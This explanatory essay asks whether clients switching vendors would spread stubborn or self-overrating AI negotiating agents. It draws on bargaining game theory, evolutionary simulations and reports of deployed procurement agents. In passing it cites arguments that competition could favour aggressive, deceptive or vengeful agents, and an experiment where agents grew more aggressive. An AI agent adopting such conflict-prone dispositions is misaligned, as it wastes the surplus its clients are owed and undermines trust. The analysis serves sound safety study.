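# Would competition between vendors favour stubborn AI negotiators?

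## The question and the argument behind it

An AI negotiating agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that bargains over price and terms for a client. Several firms sell such agents, mostly to companies that buy from many suppliers. Economists have built models of bargaining in which successful types of bargainer multiply, and some of these models favour bargainers who never concede or who overrate their own position. If clients drop agents that get them poor deals, the market might favour the same traits in software.

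Suppose a pump maker needs a year's supply of seals. It rents an AI agent from one vendor to negotiate with the seal maker's agent, which comes from another vendor. If the pump maker dislikes the deal, it can rent a different vendor's agent next quarter.

A second seal maker has quoted the pump maker $110,000 for the same order. That quote is the pump maker's *outside option*, what it can get elsewhere if these talks fail, so its *reservation price*, the most it should pay here, is $110,000. The first seal maker could sell the same factory time to another customer for $80,000, so its own reservation price, the least it should take, is $80,000. Any price in between leaves both companies better off than no deal. The $30,000 gap is the *surplus*, the total gain from a deal, and the price determines how the two companies split it. At $95,000 each company gains $15,000. At $104,000 the seal maker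 gains $24,000 and the pump maker $6,000.

If the talks end without a deal, that is an *impasse*, and the whole surplus is gone. There may be more to lose. Suppose the second supplier delivers late and the pump line stands still for two days, at a cost of $12,000. That is a *disagreement cost*: what a side loses through an impasse beyond its share of the surplus. (Strictly, one could fold the stoppage into the reservation price, since a buyer facing it ought to pay up to $122,000. Keeping the two apart is only bookkeeping, but it makes it easy to ask what happens when failure gets dearer and nothing else changes.)

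### Three things people call hard bargaining

Suppose the seal maker's agent asks for $104,000 in its first message and does not change its price. An agent that makes one demand and never lowers it is a *rigid agent*, which much of the literature calls "obstinate". A *flexible agent* adapts its demand to what it expects the counterpart to insist on. Facing the $104,000 demand, a flexible buyer's agent takes the deal, because gaining $6,000 is better than gaining nothing. But if the buyer's agent is also rigid and will not go above $86,000, no price satisfies both, and they lose the $30,000 that a deal would have gained them in total.

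An agent with *valuation bias* instead acts as if its alternatives or its goods were worth more than they are. Suppose the pump maker's agent treats the rival quote as $98,000 when it is $110,000. This agent makes concessions, but only up to $98,000. If the two agents tend to settle halfway between the limits they act on, the price falls from $95,000 to $89,000, so the mistake saves the client $6,000. But if the seller's true floor is $100,000, the mistake hurts the client, because the agent walks away from a price of $105,000 that would have suited both companies.

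An agent can be curt or charming without changing the prices it would accept. The bargaining models describe a bargainer by what it demands and what it agrees to, with no variable for tone. *Toughness* therefore means any disposition to hold out for more, which includes rigid demands and valuation bias but not a harsh tone. An agent can also be friendly and tough at once. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes one from a large MIT study, nicknamed "Therapist 2.0", that was instructed to build rapport first and then use what it had learned to claim value.

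Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the distinction matters. Anthropic had agents running on its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, and in the version whose trades were actually carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees asked for a friendly approach, while others wanted their agent to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive buyers paid no less, either. The test is imperfect because an instruction to "lowball at first" concerns the demand as much as the manner, and the sums were small, with a median price of $12. Still, most of the aggressive sellers' apparent advantage was associated with their higher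 asking prices.

### Where negotiation agents are in use

Companies have used software to negotiate with suppliers for some years. In April 2021, Fortune reported on Pactum, a start-up of 28 people whose program was already negotiating Walmart supplier deals too small to get much attention from a human team. By July 2026, according to PYMNTS, Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale, on contracts with binding terms. Pactum says in *Can AI Negotiate* that its agents can handle up to 10,000 supplier negotiations at once.

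A newer vendor, Vertice, negotiates software purchases. In June 2026 it announced its takeover of another procurement firm, Vendr, and said the two together had more than 1,000 customers. On 8 September it launched an agent called Ana, which had by then handled $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations (Vertice, 2026). The average was roughly $125,000 per negotiation, about the size of the pump maker's contract. Vertice's sales page, *Autonomous Negotiation Agent*, advertises average savings of 18%. All these figures come from the vendors themselves, who have an incentive to pick flattering ones.

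Most of this happens at the small end of corporate buying. In October 2026 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, relayed the account of Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent firm Lio. Large companies, Keil said, used not to haggle over purchases below $50,000 because they had nobody free to do it. Lio's clients begin by approving every round of an agent's negotiation, and then raise the sums it may handle alone from thousands of dollars to tens and in some cases hundreds of thousands. For really large contracts, people stay in the room. An executive at the compliance firm Vanta expects the same of software buying in general, with a human in the loop for every deal of seven figures or more, as Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reported in November. (The Amazon service that prompted that article lets agents choose and pay for software within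 a budget. It is about buying, and haggling doesn't come into it.)

Consumers are further behind. Perplexity's Comet browser, the subject of a court fight with Amazon (Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*), can browse a shop and place an order for its user, but that isn't haggling either. In Business Leader's *Agentic commerce* (September 2026), the futurologist Magnus Lindkvist forecasts that agents will negotiate for shoppers at scale in 2030, though he saw only "a mild interest" among companies so far in letting agents haggle with each other. The clearest case of agents negotiating on both sides is still Anthropic's office market.

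Keil argued that a mediocre negotiating agent carries almost no risk because it always beats not negotiating. That is a good sales pitch, and it may well be true for small purchases. But a client who only compares an agent with no agent at all doesn't learn which vendor's agent is better, and competition between vendors starts to matter only when clients compare their agents with each other.

### From switching clients to tough agents

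*Selection* here means that kinds of agent scoring better on the clients' measure gain clients from kinds scoring worse. If one vendor's clients keep getting cheaper seals than another's, some of the second vendor's clients move, and the first vendor's kind of agent conducts a larger share of all negotiations. The comparison with evolution is loose in that vendors design their agents on purpose. They can copy a rival's tough agent, or foresee trouble and build a milder one, before any client leaves.

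In AI safety, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists selection pressures as one of seven factors that can make systems of many AI agents go wrong. Training is the main selection pressure today, but Hammond, Chan and colleagues also include developers and users replacing agents according to how the agents perform after release, which they think could come to matter more. They argue that competition could favour conflict-prone dispositions such as aggression, deception and vengefulness, for example where an agent is scored relative to others. They add that a behaviour's success can depend on how common it already is, and that the outcome depends on how quickly users adopt and drop agents.

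The same report discusses bargaining in a different chapter, on private information. An agent that doesn't know the other side's limits has to weigh a better price against a higher risk of refusal, so some talks fail even though a deal was possible. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable AI may not prevent these failures, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of skill. Elsewhere they mention that a negotiating agent could become badly overconfident if its training covered too narrow a range of counterparts. The chapter on selection mentions negotiation only in passing, for instance in a footnote on a 2023 experiment where repeated play and self-critique made language-model agents more aggressive bargainers. It doesn't claim that clients who switch vendors would fill the market with stubborn negotiators.

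Somebody who wanted to make that claim would need four premises:

1. Toughness raises what an agent wins.
2. Agents from different vendors differ in toughness, and the differences last.
3. Clients see deal outcomes and move to the agents with better ones.
4. The outcomes clients see track what they really gain.

Therefore tough agents spread.

Whether toughness raises what an agent wins depends on the agent it is negotiating with. A seller's agent that demands $104,000 gains $24,000 against a flexible buyer's agent and nothing against one that won't go above $86,000. So the premise can hold when most agents are flexible and stop holding as rigid ones become common, and the evolutionary models are largely an attempt to work out what mix of the two would result. The premise also fails if counterparts can recognise a rigid agent early and deal with someone else, or if impasses stop the production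 line often enough to cancel the gains.

The claim about lasting differences looks shaky, because much of an agent's toughness may depend on the client's settings. Vertice has its clients set price limits, acceptable contract lengths and the points at which a human must take over, and the agent then holds its position within those limits. A pump maker that wants a harder bargain can change a setting without changing vendor. Tough settings might still spread as clients learn what works, but not because clients switch vendors. Differences would also shrink if vendors copied one another quickly, or if they all built on the same few underlying models, which Hammond and colleagues think likely for AI agents in general. But they also report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit the successful strategies.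 Agents running on Claude cooperated 80 to 90% of the time throughout, those on GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, and those on Gemini often fell below 60%. Those models are long out of date and the game didn't involve bargaining, but the results suggest that models from different companies can differ in disposition even when their abilities are similar.

Clients might also fail to see which agent serves them better. In two of the four parallel versions of its office market, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred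 their Haiku results when shown both sets. A purchasing department with price benchmarks would presumably judge its deals better than these participants did, but it still wouldn't see what deal another vendor's agent would have got.

In the same experiment, the choice of model mattered far more than the instruction to be aggressive. This may weaken the argument, because clients who seek better deals could end up with more capable agents, and toughness would spread only if those agents were also tough.

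The remaining problem is that what clients see can differ from what they gain. Suppose a flexible agent negotiates ten contracts like the pump maker's, closes them all at $95,000, and gains its client $150,000. A rigid agent holds out for $86,000, closes five, and gains $120,000, or just $60,000 if each of the five failures also stops the line for $12,000. If vendors report the average gain per completed deal, the rigid agent shows $24,000 and the flexible one $15,000, so a client who trusts that figure switches to the rigid agent and gains less. Tough agents can therefore spread even where toughness doesn't pay, and a failure of the fourth premise may speed up the outcome the argument predicts. The failure can also work against tough agents, because a client that counts every lost supplier as a disgrace will drop a tough agent that was making it money.

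## Agents that never lower their demand

Economists usually study how rigid and flexible bargainers fare against each other with the *Nash demand game*, a simple game that the mathematician John Nash set out in 1953. Two players bargain over a surplus of fixed size, and each names the amount it wants without knowing the other's demand. Each player gets what it demanded if the two demands fit within the surplus; otherwise the talks end in an impasse and both get nothing.

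The rules don't determine how the surplus is split. Suppose one player demands 70% of it and the other 30%. A player that asked for more would cause an impasse, and one that asked for less would get less, so neither can gain by changing its own demand alone. Game theorists call such a pair of demands a *Nash equilibrium*. The same reasoning holds for 50–50, 80–20 and every other split that uses up the surplus. *Does Evolution Solve the Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Robles, 2000) gives the extreme case, in which one player demands everything except the smallest unit of money and the other can do no better than ask for that unit.

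Some economists narrow the choice with further assumptions. Rasmusen, for example, lets bargainers choose how tough to be and arrives at an equal split, because whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. Evolutionary models instead start with a population that contains several kinds of bargainer and calculate which kinds become more common.

### One rigid kind and one flexible kind

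In this example, the surplus is 1 and every rigid agent demands 0.7 of it. A flexible agent can tell which type it faces. It accepts 0.3 from a rigid agent and splits the surplus equally with another flexible one. Two rigid agents reach an impasse because their demands add up to 1.4. The example leaves out disagreement costs, so an impasse is worth 0 to each side.

| | Against a rigid agent | Against a flexible agent |
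|---|---|---|
| A rigid agent gets | 0 | 0.7 |
| A flexible agent gets | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the pump maker's negotiation, where the surplus is $30,000, a rigid seller's agent would insist on $101,000 and a rigid buyer's agent would refuse to pay more than $89,000. Two flexible agents would settle at $95,000.

Write *p* for the proportion of agents that are rigid, and suppose that agents meet at random. A rigid agent gains only when it meets a flexible one, so on average it gets

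0.7 × (1 − *p*).

A flexible agent gets something from everybody, and its average is

0.3 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*).

The two averages are equal when *p* is 0.4. For any rigid demand *d* above one half, the same calculation gives

*p* = (*d* − 1/2) / (1/2),

or how far the demand exceeds one half, divided by one half. This is the *stable share*, the proportion of rigid agents at which rigid and flexible agents do equally well, so that neither gains clients.

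When 40% of agents are rigid, the chance that both agents in a negotiation are rigid is 0.4 × 0.4, so 16% of all talks fail. Everyone averages 0.42, compared with 0.5 if all agents were flexible. For contracts like the pump maker's, that is $12,600 a negotiation instead of $15,000. Clients with rigid agents end up doing no better than other clients, and worse than if nobody had hired a rigid agent.

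According to the formula, rigid agents are more common when they demand more. If they demand 0.6, their stable share is 20%, and 4% of talks fail. If they demand 0.9, their share is 80%, and 64% of talks fail, which leaves every agent with an average of 0.18. Flexible agents limit the spread of rigid ones by getting more from them than another rigid agent would. This advantage is small when the demand is 0.9, because giving way earns a flexible agent only 0.1, hardly more than an impasse would.

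The demand game also has just one round, so the deal fails at once if the demands are incompatible, whereas real talks can continue. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025), stubborn bargainers choose their opening demand before a stage in which concessions are possible. When stubborn bargainers are common, the two sides either agree immediately or face long delays. Some of the 16% might therefore be late deals, which waste less than failed ones.

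### Which way clients move

The calculation so far finds the point where the two kinds of agent do equally well, but it doesn't show that a market would reach that point. To study whether it would, evolutionary theorists use the *replicator equation*, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978 and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives step by step. In this equation, a kind of agent gains share when it earns more than the market average and loses share when it earns less. Its share changes faster when the gap is bigger and when that kind is already more common.

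In symbols, let *R* be the average gain of rigid agents, *F* that of flexible agents, and *M* the average over the whole market. Then

*dp*/*dt* = *p* × (*R* − *M*),

where *dp*/*dt* is the speed at which the rigid share changes. Since *M* is made up of *p* parts *R* and (1 − *p*) parts *F*, the gap *R* − *M* equals (1 − *p*) × (*R* − *F*). With the numbers of the example, *R* − *F* is 0.2 − 0.5*p*, and the equation becomes

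*dp*/*dt* = 0.5 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (0.4 − *p*).

The encyclopedia's version also divides by the market average, which changes how fast the rigid share moves but not its direction. Everything before the last bracket is positive as long as both kinds exist, so the direction depends only on the sign of the last bracket. The rigid share rises when it is below 40% and falls when it is above. At a share of 10%, rigid agents average 0.63 and flexible ones 0.48. At 70%, they average 0.21 and 0.36.

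If a vendor brings out a rigid agent when all its rivals sell flexible ones, its first clients get close to 0.7 per negotiation while everybody else gets 0.5, so other clients switch. But each new client is one more rigid counterpart for the existing clients to face. When the vendor's share reaches 40%, the advantage is gone and it stops gaining clients. Discounts could perhaps raise its share to 50%, but its clients would then average 0.35 against 0.40 for the others, and some would leave. If several vendors sell rigid agents, they can hold 40% between them.

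Biologists know this pattern from the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Hawks fight until they are hurt or the opponent backs down, and Doves retreat as soon as the opponent attacks. If the resource is worth *V* and an injury means a loss of *C*, the two strategies do equally well when the proportion of Hawks is *V*/*C*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The bargaining example has the same structure. The agents contest the difference between getting 0.7 and getting 0.3, which is 0.4, and a clash destroys the whole surplus of 1, so *V*/*C* is again 0.4. More harmful injuries mean fewer Hawks, and similarly, anything that made an impasse worse than losing the surplus would lower the stable share of stubborn agents.

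The 40% also assumes that all agents belong to one pool and any of them may meet any other. At present, vendors sell agents mostly to buyers. Suppose buyers' agents and sellers' agents form two separate groups, each with its own competition for clients. A rigid buyer's agent then does better than a flexible one as long as fewer than 40% of *sellers'* agents are rigid, and a rigid seller's agent does better as long as fewer than 40% of buyers' agents are. If the rigid share passes 40% among buyers' agents first, sellers start to do better with flexible agents, and the more flexible the sellers become, the more a buyer gains from being rigid. Eventually every buyer's agent is rigid and every seller's agent is flexible, no talks fail, and buyers take 0.7 of every surplus. Procurement may be heading closer to this outcome than to an even 40% on both sides. The rest of the example keeps to a single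 pool because the models do.

### Ellingsen's model

So far every rigid agent has had to demand 0.7. If vendors could choose the demand, the mix of 40% rigid and 60% flexible agents wouldn't last. An agent that demanded 0.9 in that market would average 0.54, while everyone else averaged 0.42. Its vendor would take over the rigid part of the market, then raise the demand to 0.95. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, let all possible demands compete with each other and with a flexible strategy.

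In this model, a rigid agent makes the same demand whoever it faces, and that demand can be anything from nothing to the whole surplus. The only flexible strategy is to identify the counterpart's strategy and play the best reply to it. Against a rigid demand of *d*, a flexible agent takes the remaining 1 − *d*. Two flexible agents get half each. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, points out that flexible agents therefore respond to rigid agents but not to each other. The equal split between flexible agents is an assumption of the model, and two agents that each tried to outguess the other might not reach it so easily.

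The model also needs agents to recognise each other's strategy, because commitment works only if the flexible agent knows that it has to give way. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, note that Ellingsen appeals to some form of truthful communication but doesn't explain how it works. They suggest reading the two kinds of agent as having different degrees of commitment before the talks begin, as when a union or an employer makes public statements that limit, to varying degrees, how far it can back down. How the result changes when recognition is imperfect is a large, separate question. Toughness can also survive outside Ellingsen's set-up. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that it can persist in a two-stage demand game and waste almost the entire surplus.

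Ellingsen found that when both sides know the size of the surplus, selection favours rigid agents that insist on at least half, and the only lasting outcome is an equal split. In an earlier version, *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1995) describes the winner as a "fair" strategy that accepts half or more and refuses anything less. Rigid agents spread in this model, but their demands are moderate enough to be compatible, so no talks fail.

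A rigid agent is *fair* if it demands 0.5 and *greedy* if it demands 0.7. Adding fair agents to the example shows how they keep greedy ones out. A greedy agent and a fair one demand 1.2 between them, so they reach an impasse.

| | Against greedy | Against fair | Against flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greedy agent gets | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A fair agent gets | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A flexible agent gets | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

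In a market where half the agents are fair and half are flexible, everyone gets 0.5. If a vendor launches a greedy agent that gets 0.7 from flexible agents and nothing from fair ones, it averages 0.35 and its clients leave. It would break even only if flexible agents made up about 71% of the market. A greedier agent would need fewer of them, but even one that demanded almost the whole surplus would need them to make up about half the market. This is why the populations that last in Ellingsen's model are those where more than half the agents are fair and the rest are flexible.

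Providing this protection puts fair agents at a disadvantage. They get nothing from a greedy agent, while flexible agents get 0.3, so each failed attempt to introduce greed shifts a little market share from fair agents to flexible ones. Fair agents also can't displace greed once it is established. In the mix of 40% greedy and 60% flexible agents, a newly launched fair agent would average 0.3, against 0.42 for the others, so fair agents have to be common before the greedy vendor arrives. In *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, Carpenter (2002) found the same limit in simulations of Ellingsen's set-up with 1,000 agents. The population didn't converge on the equal split unless it started with a certain minimum of fair agents.

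Selection also does nothing to keep the share of fair agents above one half when no greedy agents are present, because fair and flexible agents then get 0.5 from everyone. Theorists call such a population *neutrally stable*, meaning that a newcomer can't do better than the agents already there but may do just as well. A client comparing a fair vendor with a flexible one in that market would see identical deals, and might well choose between them on something else, such as the quality of their dashboards.

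### When nobody knows the size of the surplus

A fair agent has to know both sides' limits to split the difference evenly. The pump maker's agent knows its own limit of $110,000, but it can't work out that $95,000 is the midpoint unless it also knows that the seal maker would go down to $80,000.

A small example with made-up numbers shows how a varying surplus puts rigid agents at a disadvantage. Suppose the surplus is 0.8 in half of all negotiations and 1.2 in the other half. A rigid agent must fix its demand before it knows which, while a flexible agent sees both the surplus and the counterpart's demand, then takes what is left. If everyone demands 0.4, every deal closes and each agent gets 0.4, but 0.4 of the larger surplus goes unclaimed. A flexible newcomer would take that too, getting 0.4 when the surplus is small and 0.8 when it is large, an average of 0.6. If everyone demands 0.5,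 talks fail whenever the surplus is small, so rigid agents average 0.25, while a flexible newcomer gets 0.3 or 0.7, an average of 0.5. The newcomer still does better if everyone demands 0.6, averaging 0.4 to the rigid agents' 0.3.

In each case flexible agents spread at the expense of the rigid ones, which weakens the protection against greed. Ellingsen writes that "flexibility attracts greediness". Once the market is mostly flexible, an agent that rigidly demands 0.7 gets it from nearly everyone, in poor negotiations as well as rich ones, while flexible agents average 0.5 with each other. Greedy agents multiply until they often meet each other, and two of them together demand 1.4, which is more than even the larger surplus.

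Flexible agents do better in the example than in Ellingsen's model, because in the example they profit from any uncertainty at all. In Ellingsen's paper, they appear alongside greedy agents, and some talks start to fail, only when the environment is "sufficiently noisy". According to Khan's summary, with only some variation in the surplus, a stable population contains only fair agents. A little uncertainty would then favour the equal split, because it also removes the flexible agents that greedy agents could exploit.

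Corporate buying is probably the noisy case. Companies negotiating over seals or software licences keep their limits private, and those limits change with stock levels, budgets and rival quotes. A vendor could try to estimate the surplus from past contracts, and a good enough estimate would let a fair agent demand close to half. Where the estimates are poor, insisting on a fixed price loses deals that a flexible agent would have made, and the model again predicts a mix of flexible and greedy agents with regular impasses.

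### How lasting is the equal split?

Even when the size of the surplus is known, Ellingsen's result is only neutrally stable, so chance can still upset it. The economists Dawid and Dermietzel tested how easily this happens in a computer simulation published in 2006. Their 100 agents could choose any of eleven rigid demands, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, or Ellingsen's flexible strategy. In each period the program paired the agents at random and each pair bargained once. If the demands left something over, the pair shared it in proportion to what they had asked for. From time to time agents reconsidered their strategy and copied a successful one, but with a probability of 1% they ended up with a random strategy instead, which represented error or experiment. Each run lasted 50,000 periods.

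Without the flexible strategy, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. Dawid and Dermietzel tried many settings and found this result very robust. Once they allowed the flexible strategy, the accommodating agents that used it made the market unstable, and the equal split repeatedly emerged, lasted a long while and then collapsed.

One of their runs, in which agents copied others with a probability proportional to the others' success, shows how a collapse happens. For almost 20,000 periods nearly all agents were fair. Then flexible agents gained ground, partly by chance and partly because a few agents appeared that rigidly demanded only 0.2, and flexible agents gain more from these than fair agents do. The shift wasn't visible in the deals, because fair and flexible agents still split everything equally. Around period 23,000 a handful of agents appeared that demanded the whole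 surplus. The many flexible agents gave it to them, so the strategy looked very successful, and others copied it until the fair and flexible agents had both vanished. Everyone then demanded everything, and average gains were close to zero.

Recovery took nearly 10,000 periods. Rigid agents began to make deals with each other when their demands added up to the whole surplus, with one asking for more than half and the other for the rest. Flexible agents did well among them and came back. That made it profitable to demand the whole surplus again, and the market collapsed again. The cycle ended only when a collapse happened to leave fair agents in the majority.

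For their main comparison, Dawid and Dermietzel used *tournament selection*. An agent that reconsiders compares the average gains of each of a random group of others and copies whichever did best. With a larger group, the agent can find out more about the success of others, and selection is stronger. They ran every setting 20 times.

When all agents reconsidered together every 50 periods and each saw the results of only five others, demands lay on average 0.22 away from one half, and the average gain was 0.297. Since a completed deal gives the two sides 0.5 each on average, roughly 41% of negotiations must have failed, compared with 16% in the market with a single greedy demand. When agents could see the results of all 100, the average distance from one half fell to 0.03 and the average gain rose to 0.46, which corresponds to about 8% of negotiations failing. Across all twelve combinations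 of settings, the average distance stayed between 0.03 and 0.22, and in nearly every comparison it shrank as agents saw the results of more others.

Stronger selection helps, which is perhaps surprising given the worry that competition makes agents tougher. It didn't prevent collapses. A sample run in which everyone copied the single best agent had more collapses than the run described above, but they were far shorter. The population moved quickly from one uniform strategy to the next until it reached the fair one, and flexible agents had little time to build up unnoticed. With weak selection, a bad state could last for thousands of periods.

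How often agents reconsidered also mattered, but the direction of the effect varied. With groups of five, reconsidering every 5 periods instead of every 50 cut the distance from one half from 0.22 to 0.09, because agents got out of hopeless states sooner. When all agents could see each other, the same change raised the distance from 0.03 to 0.05. Results from five negotiations are largely luck, so the whole population could end up copying an agent that had merely met the right counterparts.

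A later analysis by Khan is more favourable to the equal split. Khan considers agents that respond to a sample of the population's past demands instead of recognising their counterpart. The analysis proves that a population of these agents is neutrally stable only if everyone demands half. But Ellingsen's populations were also neutrally stable, and occasional random changes were enough to undo that stability in the simulation. The proof also leaves out recognition, which let greedy agents profit from flexible ones.

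Companies rarely publish what they pay their suppliers, so a client choosing a negotiation agent is probably closer to the simulated agent that sees five results, which was the bad case, than to the one that sees a hundred. Real vendors also change strategy deliberately rather than at random. A vendor that noticed how many counterparts give in to a fixed demand could build an agent to exploit them, without waiting thousands of periods for one to arise by chance. Its rivals could respond with agents that refuse anything less than half.

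## Agents that overrate their position

Unlike a rigid agent, an agent with valuation bias makes concessions, but it stops too early, as the pump maker's agent did when it treated a rival quote of $110,000 as $98,000. Two rigid agents that each insist on 70% of the surplus reach an impasse however large the surplus is, whereas two biased agents fail only when the surplus is smaller than their combined errors. Suppose the seal maker's agent also overrates its position by $12,000 and refuses anything below $92,000. Both agents would still accept any price between $92,000 and $98,000, and if they meet halfway the price is $95,000, the same as between two accurate agents. If the true surplus had been $20,000, less than their combined error of $24,000, no price would have been acceptable to both.

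*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) starts from two errors of this sort that psychologists and economists have documented in human negotiators. One is the endowment effect, the tendency of people to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The other is self-serving bias, which leads each side in a lawsuit, for example, to overrate its own case. A negotiator who is wrong about the alternatives will sometimes refuse a good deal, so one might expect competition to weed out such errors.

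### Why a small error costs so little

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) give the general argument against that expectation in *What to maximize if you must*. They prove that in almost every game of a broad class, some degree of bias raises a player's real gains, because other players respond to it. In their model, each player acts on a distorted version of its true payoff, but which kinds of player spread depends on the true payoff. Successful kinds may spread because others imitate them, or because they take part in a larger share of all interactions, much as happens when an agent wins clients.

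Let *t* be the size of an agent's bias, with *t* = 0 for an accurate agent. Let *x* be what the agent does, *y* what the counterpart does, and *g* the client's real gain, which depends on both. A slight increase in the bias changes the gain at the rate

*dg*/*dt* = (∂*g*/∂*x*) × (*dx*/*dt*) + (∂*g*/∂*y*) × (*dy*/*dt*).

The first product is the effect of the agent's own mistake. The term *dx*/*dt* is how much the agent's behaviour shifts, and ∂*g*/∂*x* is how much that shift changes the gain if the counterpart carries on as before. An accurate agent is already doing the best it can against the counterpart, so its gain is at a maximum, where ∂*g*/∂*x* is zero, and the first product vanishes. The second product is the effect of the counterpart's response. It multiplies how far the counterpart changes its behaviour on meeting a slightly biased agent by what that change is worth to the client.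 This product need not be zero, and in almost all the games Heifetz and colleagues consider it isn't.

A small bias loses the client very little, but as the bias grows, the loss rises much faster than the gain. Suppose the surplus in the pump maker's negotiations is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $60,000, and its agent overrates the outside option by $100 while the counterpart is accurate. In nearly every deal, the price moves $50 in the pump maker's favour. The agent loses the deals with a surplus below $100, but those are one negotiation in 600 and would have earned the client $25 each on average, so the loss is about four cents per negotiation. If the error is a hundred times bigger, at $10,000, the gain is about $4,170 per negotiation and the loss is $417, ten thousand times what it was.

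The proof does not establish whether the useful bias is upwards or downwards. Heifetz and Spiegel (2001), in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, show that this depends on how the other side reacts. In their main example, two people choose how much effort to put into an interaction, and optimists overrate what their effort will bring. If one person's effort hurts the other and makes the other put in less, moderate optimists take over the population. If it hurts the other and makes the other put in more, moderate pessimists do. The case for tough negotiators therefore depends on their counterparts giving way. If counterparts responded to toughness with more toughness, the same reasoning could favour soft agents.

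It also needs a counterpart who adjusts to this particular agent. Nobody does that in a large anonymous market, and Heifetz and Spiegel argue that competition there favours accuracy. An agent that picks software from a list of posted prices gains nothing by overrating its alternatives and misses some good purchases.

"Almost every game" also leaves out some kinds of bargaining, so bargaining needs its own models. The proof requires payoffs that change smoothly with the players' choices, so it doesn't apply to the demand game, where asking for a dollar too much destroys the whole deal. It generally doesn't apply to games with private information either, because these tend to have a continuum of equilibria, and it is unclear which one a slight bias would lead to.

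Heifetz and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to delegation: in almost every game they cover, a client can gain by hiring an agent whose aims differ from the client's own. On this view, a client who knows exactly what its outside option is worth might still want an agent that overrates it.

### How far the bias would go

The following example is a simplified illustration rather than a published model. The surplus *S* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Agent 1 acts as if its outside option were better than it is by *t*₁, and agent 2 does the same by *t*₂. Both see the surplus and both biases. They make a deal only if *S* is at least *t*₁ + *t*₂, and then they split what appears to be left equally, so agent 1 really gains

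(*S* + *t*₁ − *t*₂) / 2.

A deal happens with probability 1 − *t*₁ − *t*₂. When one does, agent 1 gains (1 + 3*t*₁ − *t*₂)/4 on average, because the deals that survive are the larger ones. Its average over all negotiations is the product,

(1 − *t*₁ − *t*₂) × (1 + 3*t*₁ − *t*₂) / 4.

| Average gain of an agent with | Counterpart's bias 0 | Counterpart's bias 1/4 | Counterpart's bias 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
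| Bias 0 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.063 |
| Bias 1/4 | 0.328 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Bias 1/2 | 0.313 | 0.141 | 0 |

In each column, a bias of 1/4 does better than either no bias or a bias of 1/2. To find the best bias exactly, take the derivative of the average gain with respect to *t*₁, which is (1 − 3*t*₁ − *t*₂)/2. It is zero when

*t*₁ = (1 − *t*₂) / 3.

An agent facing an accurate counterpart does best if it overrates its outside option by 1/3 of the largest possible surplus. Two agents each have the best bias against the other when both overrate by 1/4. Half of all possible deals then fail, and each side gains an average of 0.1875 of the largest surplus, compared with 0.25 if both were accurate. If surpluses range from zero to $60,000, each agent would overrate its outside option by $15,000, and its average gain per negotiation would fall from $15,000 to $11,250.

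Selection would lead to a bias of 1/4 by elimination, a process that Heifetz and Spiegel use in their own model. Suppose agents start with biases spread between 0 and 1. Since no counterpart has a bias below 0, the best bias is never above 1/3, so agents above 1/3 lose clients to agents at 1/3. Once those agents are gone, no counterpart is above 1/3, so the best bias is never below 2/9, and agents below 2/9 lose out. The next round removes agents above 7/27, or about 0.26, and the range keeps narrowing towards 1/4.

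So all agents end up with the same moderate bias, whereas the market with rigid agents settled at 40% rigid and 60% flexible. The bias stays the same even if buyers' and sellers' agents form separate pools. With rigid agents, separate pools drove one side to become entirely rigid and the other entirely flexible. With biased agents, if buyers' agents started at 1/3, the best reply for sellers' agents would be 2/9, the best reply to that would be 7/27, and both sides would approach 1/4. But if only buyers used agents that compete for clients, and suppliers still judged their position accurately, buyers' agents would settle at 1/3. A third of negotiations would then fail, and buyers would average 0.33 and suppliers 0.11.

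Ellingsen's fair agents, which insist on exactly half of the true surplus, could change this result. A counterpart with a bias of 1/4 accepts half whenever the surplus is at least 1/2, so a fair agent averages 0.1875 against it, the same as another biased agent would. But two fair agents close every deal and average 0.25, so fair agents would gain clients. They can insist on exactly half only because everyone in the example knows the size of the surplus. Companies usually don't know it, and a biased agent needs to know only its own limit and how much to exaggerate it.

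### Moderate toughness when limits are private

Heifetz and Segev studied the harder case, in which each side's valuation is private. In their model, each agent can see how tough the other is, but not the exact price at which the other would walk away. Agents meet at random, and biases that bring larger real gains become more common. For a certain class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

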